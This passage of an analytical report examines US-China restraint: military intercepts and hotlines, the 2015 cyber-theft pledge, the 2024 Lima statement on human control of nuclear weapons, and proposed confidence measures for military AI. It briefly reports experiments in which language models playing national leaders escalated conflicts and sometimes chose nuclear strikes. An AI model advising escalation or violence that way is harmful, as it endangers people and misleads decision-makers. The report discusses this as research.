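A decision by Chinese leaders fits the timing of the surge much better than the rules or the talks do. The same rules applied before, during and after it. Risky intercepts became common in autumn 2021, almost a year before Beijing suspended the maritime talks, and became rare again months before the talks resumed in April 2024. Ratner had called the intercepts a "centralized campaign" to make the United States change its operations. If so, Beijing could also have ordered them to stop.

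If so, this is real restraint in a way that the pause in satellite tests may not be, because China stopped doing something it had been doing regularly. It probably wanted calmer relations with Washington. The United States may have helped sustain the restraint. It sent warships or aircraft through the Taiwan Strait only three times in 2025, far fewer than in Biden's first year, and stopped announcing every passage. The two reductions look a little like a tacit bargain, but the American one came after the Chinese one, and nobody has shown that either depended on the other.

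American allies have not had the same benefit. In December 2025 Chinese aircraft locked their weapons radar onto Japanese planes and fired flares at Philippine patrol aircraft. On 29 December, during a large exercise around Taiwan, one Chinese fighter fired flares at a Taiwanese F-16 and another flew close behind a second F-16, "basically in firing position", according to a person briefed on the encounter. In October 2026 the Philippines accused a Chinese fighter of repeatedly flying close to one of its patrol aircraft, while China said the plane had illegally entered Chinese airspace (CNA's *China, Philippines trade accusations over South China Sea aircraft encounter* (2026)). Beijing can apparently spare American crews while it keeps up pressure on others. This is a risky way to avoid a confrontation with Washington, because the United States has defence treaties with both Japan and the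 Philippines.

### Channels that close in protest

Beijing suspended the maritime meetings and cancelled other military talks in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The maritime meetings did not resume for twenty months, according to UA.News' *US and China agree 2027 maritime working group agenda*. The Department of War says some of the routine exchanges that resumed in 2024 had already been dormant since 2020 or earlier.

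Incidents continued while the talks were suspended. In February 2023 the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, and China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, Lloyd Austin. On 3 June a Chinese destroyer cut across the bow of an American one in the Taiwan Strait. Captains could still radio each other, but the suspension affected meetings and calls between the more senior officers who would have had to stop the crisis from growing if the ships had collided.

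Suspending talks let Beijing protest without giving up much, as it did again with the nuclear consultations two years later. The Department of War concludes from China's record of cancellations that Beijing treats military contacts as a tool to "punish or reward" the United States. Washington has also used contact this way, suspending military exchanges after the Tiananmen Square killings in 1989 and postponing its Secretary of State's trip to Beijing over the balloon.

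The events that lead a government to close a hotline in protest also make accidents more likely. Suppose ten months in every hundred are tense, and a government closes the line in eight of those and in two of the calm ones. The line is then open 90% of the time overall, but only 20% of the time in tense months. A good record in quiet years is therefore weak evidence that a hotline will work in a crisis. The AI incident channel agreed in September 2026 could have the same weakness.

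Beijing may also see some value in not answering, because American commanders may take more risks near China if they are sure that a call will get them out of trouble. A better line would not change that, nor would it help if the Chinese officer who answers has little to say until political leaders have decided on a position.

In November 2023, Biden secured Xi's agreement to resume military contacts, which then returned in stages. Defence officials held policy talks in January 2024, and the maritime working group met in April to review recent incidents (U.S. Air Force's *U.S., Chinese military officials resume talks on operational safety*). In September the American commander in the region spoke by video with the Chinese general responsible for the South China Sea. But China refused a meeting with Austin that November and ignored a call request from America's top general late in the year.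 It still held the maritime talks in November, four months after suspending the nuclear consultations. Beijing apparently finds talks about collisions more useful, or at least less threatening, than talks about nuclear weapons.

### The channels in 2026

The maritime talks resumed in April 2025, after Trump's return to office, and the two militaries met again that November, "after several months of trade tensions" (The Straits Times' *US, China held maritime security talks in Hawaii, Chinese navy says*). The two sides discussed typical encounters between their forces, much as the Soviet and American navies had done. But the Chinese navy also criticised American operations in its public statement, whereas the Cold War reviews had worked partly because they stayed out of politics.

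In 2026 the working group met in Hawaii on 28 and 29 May and in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, alongside the annual meeting of more senior officers. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports that the two sides reviewed how each had followed the encounter rules and chose topics for 2027. A separate group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November and discussed adding new channels, according to UDN's *與川習會同時 美中舉行海上軍事安全磋商* (2026). The Chinese general responsible for the area around Taiwan had also led a delegation to a regional defence conference in Canada, where Chinese officers met Americans.

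These are probably the busiest military contacts between the two countries since 2022, but they have taken place in favourable conditions. The Shanghai talks overlapped with Trump's meeting with Xi in Shenzhen, when neither government had much reason to stage a protest. Hong Kong media have reported that the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, and the American commander in the Pacific, Admiral Samuel Paparo, may soon visit China. Paparo's visit would be the first by an officer in his post since 2015. The Chinese defence ministry has not confirmed either trip, and another large arms sale to Taiwan would give China an obvious reason to cancel them.

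## The 2015 pledge on commercial cyber theft

In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed to give up one kind of hacking, the theft of business secrets to help companies compete. Hacking is a hard test of whether rivals can keep a promise without trust, because a company may not learn for years that someone has copied its files, and may never learn who did it. A pilot, by contrast, knows at once when another aircraft comes too close. Neither side could inspect the other, but Beijing had reason to fear American sanctions.

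### What Obama and Xi promised

At the White House on 25 September, Obama announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of intellectual property through computer networks for commercial advantage. Xi repeated the commitment more briefly, according to the American Presidency Project's *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the full wording in its *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015). The pledge covers trade secrets and other confidential business information taken "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors".

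The two governments also agreed to answer each other's requests for help in investigating hackers, hold ministerial talks twice a year and set up a hotline. The talks would review how quickly and well each side answered these requests, but not whether either government was stealing, so the pledge itself was unchecked. Washington planned to judge the pledge by whether China "picks up the phone, investigates, and makes arrests", as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Quick Reactions to the U.S.-China Cybersecurity Agreement* put it.

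The pledge required little of the United States, since Obama said it did not steal secrets for commercial gain anyway. Xi could promise to abstain without admitting that China stole such secrets, and *China-US Cyber Agreements* (China-US Focus, 2015) even argued that he had outmanoeuvred Washington this way. But according to Burke's *The Obama-Xi Summit and the Prospects for a Global Norm* (2021), no Chinese leader had previously accepted the American distinction between hacking for business and hacking for national security. Two months after the pledge, the leaders of the G20 group of large economies adopted nearly the same words.

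The pledge did not cover ordinary espionage. Burke thinks both presidents tacitly accepted that each would go on hacking for national security, and neither said where the line between that and commercial theft was. In August 2014 American prosecutors had charged a Chinese businessman, Su Bin, over stolen data on the F-22 and F-35 fighters. If hackers took such designs after the pledge, Beijing could say they were for its air force, and Washington would struggle to call it a breach. The pledge also did not bar either government from breaking into a power grid or a water system to prepare for a wartime attack.

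### Criminal charges and the threat of sanctions

The United States had accused Chinese hackers of stealing hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of business secrets. On 19 May 2014 it charged five officers of the PLA's Unit 61398 with hacking five companies and a trade union. These were its first criminal charges against foreign officials for this kind of hacking.

Prosecutors tried to show who had benefited, though no court has tested their allegations. They alleged that in 2010 one officer took pipe designs from Westinghouse while it was building four nuclear plants in China and negotiating with a Chinese state company. They also alleged that in 2012 another officer took files on SolarWorld's costs, at about the time the US Commerce Department found that Chinese manufacturers were selling solar products below fair value. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Five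 Chinese Military Hackers for Cyber Espionage Against U.S. Corporations*, Unit 61398 also assigned an officer to do programming for a state company, which included creating a secret database about the iron and steel industries.

China responded by summoning the American ambassador and suspending cooperation on cyber issues (Tandon, 2014, *US files first charges on hacking, infuriating China*). The officers were unlikely ever to stand trial, and Beijing made no promises for over a year.

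Sanctions threatened Chinese companies directly. In April 2015 Obama signed an order that let the government freeze the property of hackers and those who profited from their hacking. At the end of August, less than four weeks before Xi's state visit, the press reported that sanctions were nearly ready. Paletta and Davis (2015) reported in *White House Readying Sanctions Plan Against Chinese Firms for Cybertheft* that officials expected to target about five companies, which could lose access to American financial markets and trading partners.

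Xi's security envoy, Meng Jianzhu, held talks in Washington from 9 to 12 September, including an all-night session. *Obama administration will hold China sanctions after all* (Hackett, 2015) reported that the two sides had reached "substantial agreement" on several cyber issues and that the administration had put off the sanctions without ruling them out. On 16 September Obama still called the thefts "an act of aggression that has to stop" (Congressional Research Service, *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*).

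The timing suggests that the threat of sanctions produced the pledge. Beijing had put up with accusations for years and criminal charges for fifteen months, but Meng was in Washington within two weeks of the reports about sanctions. Some preparatory visit would probably have happened anyway, though perhaps without an all-night session on hacking.

Fear of sanctions therefore replaced much of the trust that the pledge might otherwise have needed. American officials did not have to believe in Xi's good intentions, and Obama said that the question now was whether actions would follow words. But China still had to place some trust in the United States. A threat gives a government a reason to comply only if it expects compliance to prevent punishment. Obama said he might use sanctions "either retrospectively or prospectively", so Xi had to rely on Washington's interest in keeping the bargain.

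### How far the intrusions fell

The best public evidence of what happened next comes from FireEye, an American security company that investigates network break-ins for its clients. Its report *Redline Drawn* (2016) reviewed 72 groups that FireEye suspected of operating from China or serving Chinese state interests. It found 262 break-ins by these groups from early 2013 to mid-2016, 182 of them in the United States and the rest in 25 other countries.

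The monthly total fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). Reuters reported a 90% fall in two years and wrote that China appeared to be keeping its promise (Fortune's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016)). But FireEye found that the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the promise. The figures dropped again shortly before Xi's visit, possibly because Beijing wanted to avoid embarrassment.

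The monthly figures appear to count every intrusion under way, so a long one would appear in several months. If each of the 262 intrusions were counted only once, the average would be fewer than seven a month. Companies often discover an intrusion long after it began, so, as a blogger at emptywheel pointed out, the recent figures might rise as more victims called in FireEye. Late discoveries could exaggerate the fall in the most recent months, but they can hardly explain a decline that began two years before the study.

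A more serious problem is that FireEye counted intrusions of every kind, into governments as well as companies, and the pledge covered only some of them. A large fall in the total therefore does not show that commercial theft fell as much, and the intrusions that continued did not necessarily break the pledge. In several cases from 2016, FireEye saw hackers enter a company's network but did not see them take anything. In others, the hackers looked for navigation technology, which could be useful to both an army and a business.

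### Why Chinese hackers may have pulled back

FireEye attributed the decline to Xi's military and political reforms, public exposure of Chinese hacking, and American pressure. It saw the pledge as one event in a change that had been going on for years.

The 2014 charges could explain the decline, which began within weeks of them. But Xi was also bringing China's hackers under tighter control. He had been campaigning against corruption since early 2013, and in February 2014 he took charge of a new body for internet security. Some government hackers also worked for hire and stole from Chinese companies as well as American ones, according to The Cipher Brief's *Why Beijing Is Curbing Industrial Spying on the West*. Xi therefore had a reason to stop them regardless of what Washington did.

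The military reorganisation came too late to have started the decline. Beijing put the PLA's hackers under a new Strategic Support Force on 31 December 2015, about eighteen months after the decline began. Preparations for the change may have had some effect earlier.

The groups also did not behave as if they had all received the same order. One stopped attacking organisations in the United States and turned to Taiwan, India and Japan. Another kept breaking into chemical companies in Germany, Japan and the United States without changing its tools. FireEye doubted that Beijing directed all 72 groups to the same degree. By contrast, risky intercepts of American aircraft dropped suddenly in late 2023, and the pilots involved all belonged to one chain of command.

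Goldsmith and Williams (2018), in *The Failure of the United States' Chinese-Hacking Indictment Strategy*, think the apparent slowdown in intrusions was due more to better concealment and Xi's crackdown on freelancers than to the pledge. If they are right about concealment, China showed less restraint than FireEye's figures suggest. American prosecutors later alleged that the hacking group APT10 had operated from 2006 to 2018, including the months when FireEye counted the fewest intrusions.

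Concealment probably doesn't explain the whole fall. In November 2018 Rob Joyce of the US National Security Agency (NSA) accused China of violating the agreement, but also said attacks had dropped "dramatically" since 2015 (South China Morning Post). The NSA can see much more than a private company, and Joyce had no obvious reason to flatter Beijing. The number of intrusions most likely did fall, though fewer, better-chosen intrusions could still have taken a great deal of valuable information. The threat of sanctions is a better explanation for Xi's promise than for the fall in hacking, which had started before the threat.

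### American accusations and Chinese denials

In June 2016 a senior American official still would not say that China was fully complying, according to NDTV's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in the US*. In November 2017 the Justice Department charged three employees of Boyusec, a Chinese security firm, with stealing from Moody's Analytics, Siemens and the navigation company Trimble. Some of the alleged conduct took place after the pledge, as late as May 2017. Goldsmith and Williams (2017), in *The Chinese Hacking Indictments and the Frail “Norm” Against Commercial Espionage*, note that Washington had first asked China for help in stopping Boyusec and received "no meaningful response", so China had failed the test provided in the agreement.

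The Boyusec case is probably the best public evidence of a breach, because prosecutors addressed the purpose of the theft, stressing that the stolen Trimble technology had no military use. But they didn't charge the Chinese government. Boyusec was officially a private company, although several analysts had linked it to China's civilian intelligence service, the Ministry of State Security.

The accusations grew more frequent in 2018. Early that year the US Trade Representative concluded that intrusions in line with Chinese industrial policy had continued. In December prosecutors charged two alleged members of APT10, who they said had worked with the ministry's bureau in Tianjin. Britain, which had obtained a similar pledge in 2015, accused China of breaking its promises to Britain and the G20 (The Jakarta Post, *US indicts Chinese govt hackers over attacks in 12 countries*, 2018). Beijing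 called the charges groundless and the prosecution "a serious violation of the basic norms of international relations", according to Miller Politics' *U.S. Charges China Intelligence Officers Over Hacking Companies and Agencies*.

Some of the evidence is weaker than it looks. The Justice Department said more than 90% of its economic espionage cases over seven years involved China (U.S. Department of Justice's *Deputy Attorney General Rod J. Rosenstein Announces Charges Against Chinese Hackers*), but that figure partly reflects which cases prosecutors chose to pursue. Goldsmith and Williams count the hack of the Marriott hotel group as commercial theft, but the hackers took passport numbers, which a foreign intelligence service would want, so the hack may not have broken the pledge.

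Beijing could also argue that its thefts were lawful under its own definition of national security. A Chinese law passed less than three months before the pledge included economic security in national security, so stealing a chip design could count as protecting the nation. Burke observes that the Trump administration made the distinction between commercial and national security espionage harder to defend when it, too, began to describe economic security as part of national security.

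### Attribution in place of verification

Neither government could inspect the other's hackers, so Washington relied on attribution, which means working out who was behind an intrusion. FireEye says it never has a "smoking gun". Its analysts compare clues such as working hours, language settings, tools and choice of victims until they are reasonably confident that the same people were behind several intrusions.

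Attribution can identify a group, and occasionally an individual, but to show a breach of the pledge, the accuser also has to show that the government carried out the theft or knowingly supported it, and that the purpose was to help a company. Obama accepted Xi's point that he could not answer for all 1.3 billion Chinese. FireEye says analysts often cannot separate economic from military spying unless they know who eventually used the data. The alleged steel database in the 2014 case was unusually useful evidence because it connected the hackers to a customer.

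The accuser also has secrets to protect. Coe and Vaynman showed that a country may refuse inspectors because they could learn too much. When a country attributes cyber theft to another, the accuser bears that risk instead. To convince others, American officials may have to reveal how they watch Chinese hackers, who can then avoid being watched. If officials keep the evidence secret, Beijing can deny the accusation.

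This makes enforcement slow and disputed. Prosecutors announced the Boyusec charges six months after the last alleged theft, and the APT10 charges twelve years after that group's first alleged theft. The United States and China have not agreed on a third party to judge hacking claims, and satellites cannot photograph hacking as they could the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk.

### Access to civilian networks

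The intrusions that worry American officials most today fall outside the pledge. In February 2024 the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency jointly warned about a Chinese state-sponsored group known as Volt Typhoon. They said it had entered the networks of communications, energy, transport and water organisations and had kept its access to some of them for at least five years. The targets made little sense for ordinary spying, and the agencies concluded with high confidence that the group was preparing to disrupt essential services in a crisis or war.

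China denies this. In 2024 its National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center called Volt Typhoon an invention of American intelligence agencies. But The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that Chinese officials at a private meeting in Geneva the previous December had indirectly linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan. The Americans present took the remarks as an admission and a warning.

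The Chinese government presents itself as the victim. It has often cited the documents that Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked in 2013. FireEye says the leak weakened Washington's position just as it was starting to confront Beijing over commercial theft. In October 2025 China's Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of hacking the centre that keeps the country's standard time, on which communications, finance and power networks depend. Outsiders cannot easily check either government's account, but both have probably prepared for a cyber war.

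The 2015 bargain would be hard to repeat for infrastructure networks. In 2015, Washington asked Beijing to stop something that the United States said it did not do. A promise to stay out of infrastructure networks would require both militaries to give up access they might want in a war over Taiwan. The threat of sanctions would also be less persuasive, because a government that expects a war may value that access more than several companies' business in America. Access for spying can also look the same as access for sabotage until someone uses it.

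The rule against causing damage is weaker. In 2015 a group of UN experts, including Americans and Chinese, recommended that states not intentionally damage critical infrastructure in violation of their international obligations, and Obama and Xi welcomed the report. But the recommendation was voluntary, and it did not forbid states from getting into a network and waiting. Gompert and Saunders had proposed a firmer promise not to strike vital civilian networks first, but neither government has made it.

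By December 2026 any restraint in this area therefore depended on deterrence. Each government could expect retaliation if it caused a blackout in the other's cities. Hidden access complicates deterrence, since a government can't use it as a threat without revealing it, and the other side will then try to remove it. The AI incident channel agreed in September 2026 might help if AI agents broke into such systems by accident, but it does not commit either government to keep its own hackers out.

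### How long a threat can sustain a promise

A government tempted to steal will weigh the gain against the chance of being punished. Suppose, using invented figures, that a theft is worth 10 to China, sanctions would cost it 100, and Washington can prove half of such thefts. China then expects to gain from stealing if Washington is less than 20% likely to impose sanctions once it has proof. In early September 2015, Chinese leaders could easily have put that chance above 20%. If they later thought it was 10%, the expected loss from sanctions would be 5 per theft, half the gain.

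Chinese leaders had reason to lower their estimate of the risk of US sanctions. By the end of 2018, according to Goldsmith and Williams, the United States had used cyber sanctions against Iran, North Korea and Russia, but never against China for commercial theft. Trump's Treasury Secretary, Steven Mnuchin, reportedly blocked such sanctions that December to protect trade talks, much as Obama's officials had held back to protect a state visit. Both times, sanctions would have disrupted something else Washington wanted from Beijing, and that will usually be the case.

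Trump imposed tariffs partly over the theft of intellectual property, but he also wanted to reduce the trade deficit and change Chinese industrial policy. Beijing could not expect to end them just by restraining its hackers, so the tariffs gave it little reason to keep the pledge.

The pledge gave other countries a standard to cite, as Britain did in 2018, and it may have helped keep hacking down for a while. Because some of the decline came before the pledge, and prosecutors allege thefts up to May 2017, a generous estimate of its effect is one or two years of reduced commercial theft. Burke suggests that Xi may have regarded the pledge as a personal commitment to Obama that ended when Trump took office. The fading threat would explain the timing without that assumption. To make such a promise last, Washington would probably have had to punish at least one clear breach, accept the damage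 to the rest of the relationship, and lift the penalty when the theft stopped.

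## The 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on 16 November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They were meeting in Lima, Peru, for the last time during Biden's presidency. The agreement took about a year of persuasion, whereas the 2015 promise on hacking had taken a threat of sanctions. It didn't require either government to stop anything it was known to be doing. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, later described it in China-US Focus as the two presidents' first substantive joint statement on AI's dangers to national security.

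### Two accounts of the same sentence

According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), Biden and Xi agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The English version of China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024) uses the same words. The accounts differ slightly in the next sentence, where the leaders want to develop military AI in a prudent and responsible "manner" in the American version and to adopt a prudent and responsible "attitude" in the Chinese one. This is probably only a difference in translation.

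The match is notable because the two accounts differ elsewhere. The White House wrote that Biden raised deep concerns about Chinese cyberattacks on American infrastructure, while the Chinese ministry wrote that Xi said there was no evidence for such claims. Officials almost certainly agreed on the exact wording of the nuclear sentence before the presidents met.

That sentence doesn't mention AI, but both governments put it in a paragraph about AI, and Xinhua's *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024) made the connection explicit by adding "instead of AI". The sentence affirms a need without saying what either government will do, and neither account defines human control or provides a way to check it. The statement comes closest to an agreed but unchecked commitment.

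### From refusal to agreement

The United States had already promised on its own to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions (Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon*). When Biden met Xi at Woodside, near San Francisco, in November 2023, US officials hoped to make progress on keeping AI out of nuclear command systems. The meeting led to no formal talks on the subject, only a plan for Sullivan to keep discussing it with China's foreign minister, Wang Yi. In May 2024, the month of the first official AI talks in Geneva, State Department official Paul Dean publicly asked China and Russia to match the American promise (Asia Financial's *US asks China to declare AI will never control its nuclear arms*).

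In September 2024, nearly 100 countries took part in a summit in Seoul on responsible military AI, which produced a non-binding "Blueprint for Action". China attended but did not sign the document, according to Fortune (2024). Two months later in Lima, Xi accepted the sentence on human control of nuclear weapons.

Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". When a reporter in Lima asked him what had changed since Seoul, he declined to speak for Beijing and said, "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today" (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024).

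The wording may partly explain why China accepted the Lima statement but not the Seoul blueprint. The Seoul blueprint called for human control and involvement in "all actions" concerning the use of nuclear weapons, which could include the warnings and advice that come before a decision. The Lima statement covers only the decision to use them. China may also have preferred to agree on a text with the American president than to endorse one from a summit in a country allied with the United States.

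Chinese specialists had examined the proposal before Xi had to. Since October 2019 the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's CISS have run a "Track II" dialogue (talks among people outside government) on AI and national security. According to Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations*, the participants had agreed to emphasise human control over nuclear decisions. Nobody has shown that this influenced Xi.

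The sentence was also easy to accept. Leaders in both countries guard the power to launch nuclear weapons, and neither government wanted to give it to a machine. The commitment is the same for both countries, so China's smaller force was no obstacle. It required no inspectors, who might have learned where China hides its missiles. In the repeated game, a government would gain so little by breaking this promise that it hardly matters how long the breach would stay hidden.

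Leaders who feared that a surprise attack would kill them before they could respond might want a system that retaliated automatically, which the Lima statement rules out. China may have more reason than the United States to consider such a system, because it has fewer weapons that could survive a first strike. Neither government seems to want one now.

### How a human could still decide wrongly

Suppose that during a crisis over Taiwan an AI system combines satellite images, radar signals and intercepted messages, and reports that the other side has launched missiles. The president has perhaps ten minutes to respond. The generals, who have seen only the system's summary, advise retaliation. The president gives the order, and the report turns out to be false. The government has still kept to the 2024 statement, because a human made the decision.

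To judge the warning, the president would need to know how often such alarms are real, and being told only that the system is "99% accurate" would not be enough. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the system catches 99% of real attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000. If the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is one in a million, only about 1% of its alarms are real. If a crisis raises that chance to one in 1,000, about 91% are real, but one alarm in eleven is still false. False alarms could also become more frequent in a crisis, because armies move in ways that the system has little data on.

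Human control is more useful if the person in charge has the time and independent information to doubt the machine. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at CISS, writes in his reply to Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* that many systems supposedly under human control give people little chance to intervene, so human approval is only a formality.

AI is also moving closer to nuclear decisions. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes the Pentagon's plan to connect sensors and commanders across the armed forces. AI would analyse incoming information so that commanders could decide faster, and one of the plan's five priorities is to integrate nuclear command and communications. The Lima sentence does not forbid this. The Los Angeles Times greatly overstated the commitment when it wrote that the two sides had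 agreed to keep AI out of nuclear command and control.

Some Chinese experts don't want such a ban either. In Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, Sun calls a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic and says both sides should consider the possible benefits. A good system might recognise a false alarm that tired officers would believe. He suggests that the two governments examine each step in deploying and using nuclear weapons, identify the risks and agree on limits.

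Some evidence suggests that AI advice could be dangerous. Fujimoto and Benz cite a 2024 experiment in which researchers told five language models to act as national leaders in simulated conflicts. All five tended to escalate, and most of them occasionally chose extreme violence or nuclear weapons. A 2025 study of twelve newer models had similar results. These models are already out of date, and a simulation with no real consequences is a poor guide to how an officer would use a military system. But the experiments are a reason to test such systems carefully before a president relies on them.

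AI could also make a nuclear war more likely without advising anyone on a launch. The Center for a New American Security's *U.S.-China Competition and Military AI* (2023) includes surveillance and autonomous vehicles among the ways military AI could increase the risk of war. If AI helped the United States find China's mobile missile launchers, for example, Chinese leaders might feel pressure to use their missiles before losing them. That would still be the kind of human decision that the Lima sentence protects.

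### A precedent or an empty promise

Supporters value the statement mainly for what it might lead to. Xiao Qian of CISS, who also replied to Sisson, considers it a valuable precedent because it showed that national security concerns need not prevent agreement on existential dangers. Sullivan called it "a breaking of the seal". He had argued in Lima that the two governments had to "start somewhere", and that their inability to agree on anything about AI and nuclear weapons was itself a long-term risk.

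Sceptics can also quote Sullivan, who said in Lima that he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing control of nuclear weapons to AI. If he was right, the promise prevented nothing that was about to happen. Existing methods also can't verify that the promise is being kept. Fujimoto and Benz note that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements, such as the sensor readings taken under the INF Treaty. No comparable test can show what part an AI system plays in a launch decision. An inspector who saw a human press the button would not know whether that person had any real choice.

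The lack of verification matters little for the Lima promise, since neither side has much reason to cheat, but it matters a great deal for the agreements that might follow. The statement showed that Beijing would accept an American proposal on AI if it had to give up nothing, which was not obvious after Woodside and Seoul. It did not show that either country would give up a useful military system, or trust the other to do so. Both views of the statement are therefore partly right, but the hopeful one depends on what the governments did next.

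The two governments did little with the agreement at first. Sullivan said in Lima that he had no assurance that Donald Trump would carry it forward. He later urged the incoming administration to continue the dialogue on AI, but said it "didn't seem particularly interested". After Trump and Xi met in Busan in October 2025, both sides said they would pursue cooperation on AI, according to Xiao and colleagues, and in May 2026 the two presidents agreed to start an official dialogue. The Los Angeles Times attributes the renewed American interest to alarm about the hacking abilities of Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic. That alarm would probably have led the two governments to start talks even if Biden and Xi had never discussed nuclear weapons in Lima.

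There is no public sign that the two governments have since agreed on what human control requires. Both are adopting military AI quickly. Qi (2026) writes in *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications* that Washington wants to deploy it faster to keep its advantage on future battlefields, and that Xi has repeatedly called for faster "intelligentization", the Chinese term for building AI into the armed forces. Sun still thinks the Lima sentence could be extended. He wants Britain, France and Russia to adopt it, and thinks Trump's wish to be seen as a peace president could help.

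### Why broader rules have failed

Washington and Beijing have been much less willing to accept rules for other military uses of AI. In 2026 both declined to join a declaration on the responsible use of military AI, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. China said it favoured prudence and "human-centered" military AI but would keep building AI into its armed forces as its security required. It had also stayed out of the Seoul blueprint, so its position had changed little since then.

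The UN talks on autonomous weapons have a more ambitious goal than the 2024 statement. Once activated, these weapons select and attack targets without further human intervention. The operator may not know exactly what they will hit, or when (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Its members decide by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement.

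At the convention's review conference in December 2021, most countries wanted to negotiate binding rules on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) blames Russia, the United States, India and Israel for stopping them. The United States suggested a voluntary code of conduct instead, which won little support. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, counted China among 40 countries that wanted new law, but China supported a ban only on using these weapons.

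A ban only on using the weapons would leave China free to develop and stockpile them, much as its campaign against weapons in space did not cover its own ground-based missiles.

Support for a treaty has grown since 2021. In October 2026, 163 states in the General Assembly's disarmament committee backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument, according to the Red Cross statement in News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). A group of government experts had also agreed on what such an instrument might contain, but not on whether it should be binding. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed that the next review conference, in Geneva that November, open formal negotiations.

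About 100 countries at the conference wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan (Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*). Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. It later refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report (Løvold, 2026, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*). Early on 21 November the delegates agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over the next two years, with experts to recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" but admitted that others might see it less positively (WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*). None of these accounts names China among the countries that blocked the treaty. China may have had no need to object while Russia and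 the United States were doing so.

Limits on autonomous drones are harder to agree on than the Lima statement. An autonomous drone can keep fighting after the enemy has jammed its radio link, which would be valuable in a war over Taiwan. Neither military wants to give that up while the other might keep it. A breach would also be hard to detect, because a software update could make a remotely controlled drone autonomous without changing how it looks.

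### What American and Chinese experts propose

The members of the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue have looked for measures that go further than the Lima sentence but stop short of a weapons treaty. They first found that they lacked shared definitions of basic AI terms, so they published a joint glossary in August 2024, according to Brookings (2025). At the fourteenth round, in Munich in February 2026, more than 40 participants discussed what "loss of control" means, how to rank AI risks and how to keep dangerous AI from criminals and terrorists (CISS (2026)). David Edelman, an American participant, said in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that the dialogue rests on "mutual interest" rather than mutual trust.

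Sisson, a Brookings researcher, offers the group a way to decide which dangers to address first. A crisis can begin with a technical failure, such as an error in a model, or with a government's use of AI, such as an attack that disables a satellite. The two countries could rank these dangers by probability and harm, by the number of ways each could arise, or by how soon the technology will be ready. Sisson admits that nobody can estimate the probabilities well. Sun would start with systems close to deployment and keep watching the others.

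Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, gives the most detailed list of measures in his reply to Sisson. The list is his own rather than a joint text, though Sun also suggests advance notice and joint crisis simulations. The table gives Kahl's main proposals and a likely objection to each.

| Proposal | What it could achieve | Likely objection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shared definitions of AI failures and dangerous military acts | Officials could discuss an incident in the same terms | A definition might later count against one's own conduct |
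| Exchanges on how each military tests AI, without sharing code | Each could see how careful the other claims to be | The procedures might reveal weaknesses |
| Notice of peacetime exercises with drone swarms and similar systems | Fewer exercises would look like attacks | China already resists regular notice of missile launches |
| A promise not to fake or alter official messages with AI, and ways to check a caller's identity | Leaders could trust a hotline in a crisis | A government could deny having made a fake |
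| Human approval before any use of weapons in peacetime encounters | Ships and aircraft would be covered as well as nuclear weapons | Outsiders could not see who gave approval |
| A promise not to use AI against the other's nuclear command systems | Each could be surer of its ability to retaliate | A military might want this option in a war |

Protecting official messages seems the easiest first step. Each president needs to know that a call really comes from the other, and neither would have to give up a weapon. Requiring human approval to fire in peacetime encounters would also require little of either side, and each would at least know at once if the other had fired. That rule would not stop a pilot from deliberately flying too close.

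The promise to leave nuclear command systems alone would do more to reduce the danger of war than the Lima sentence. A government that fears losing contact with its missiles has a reason to launch early or to automate its response. But the promise would rule out an attack that a military might want to make. Neither government could easily tell whether the other had kept its word, because access to those systems could stay hidden for years, as Volt Typhoon's access to American networks did.

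## The truce over rare earths and chips

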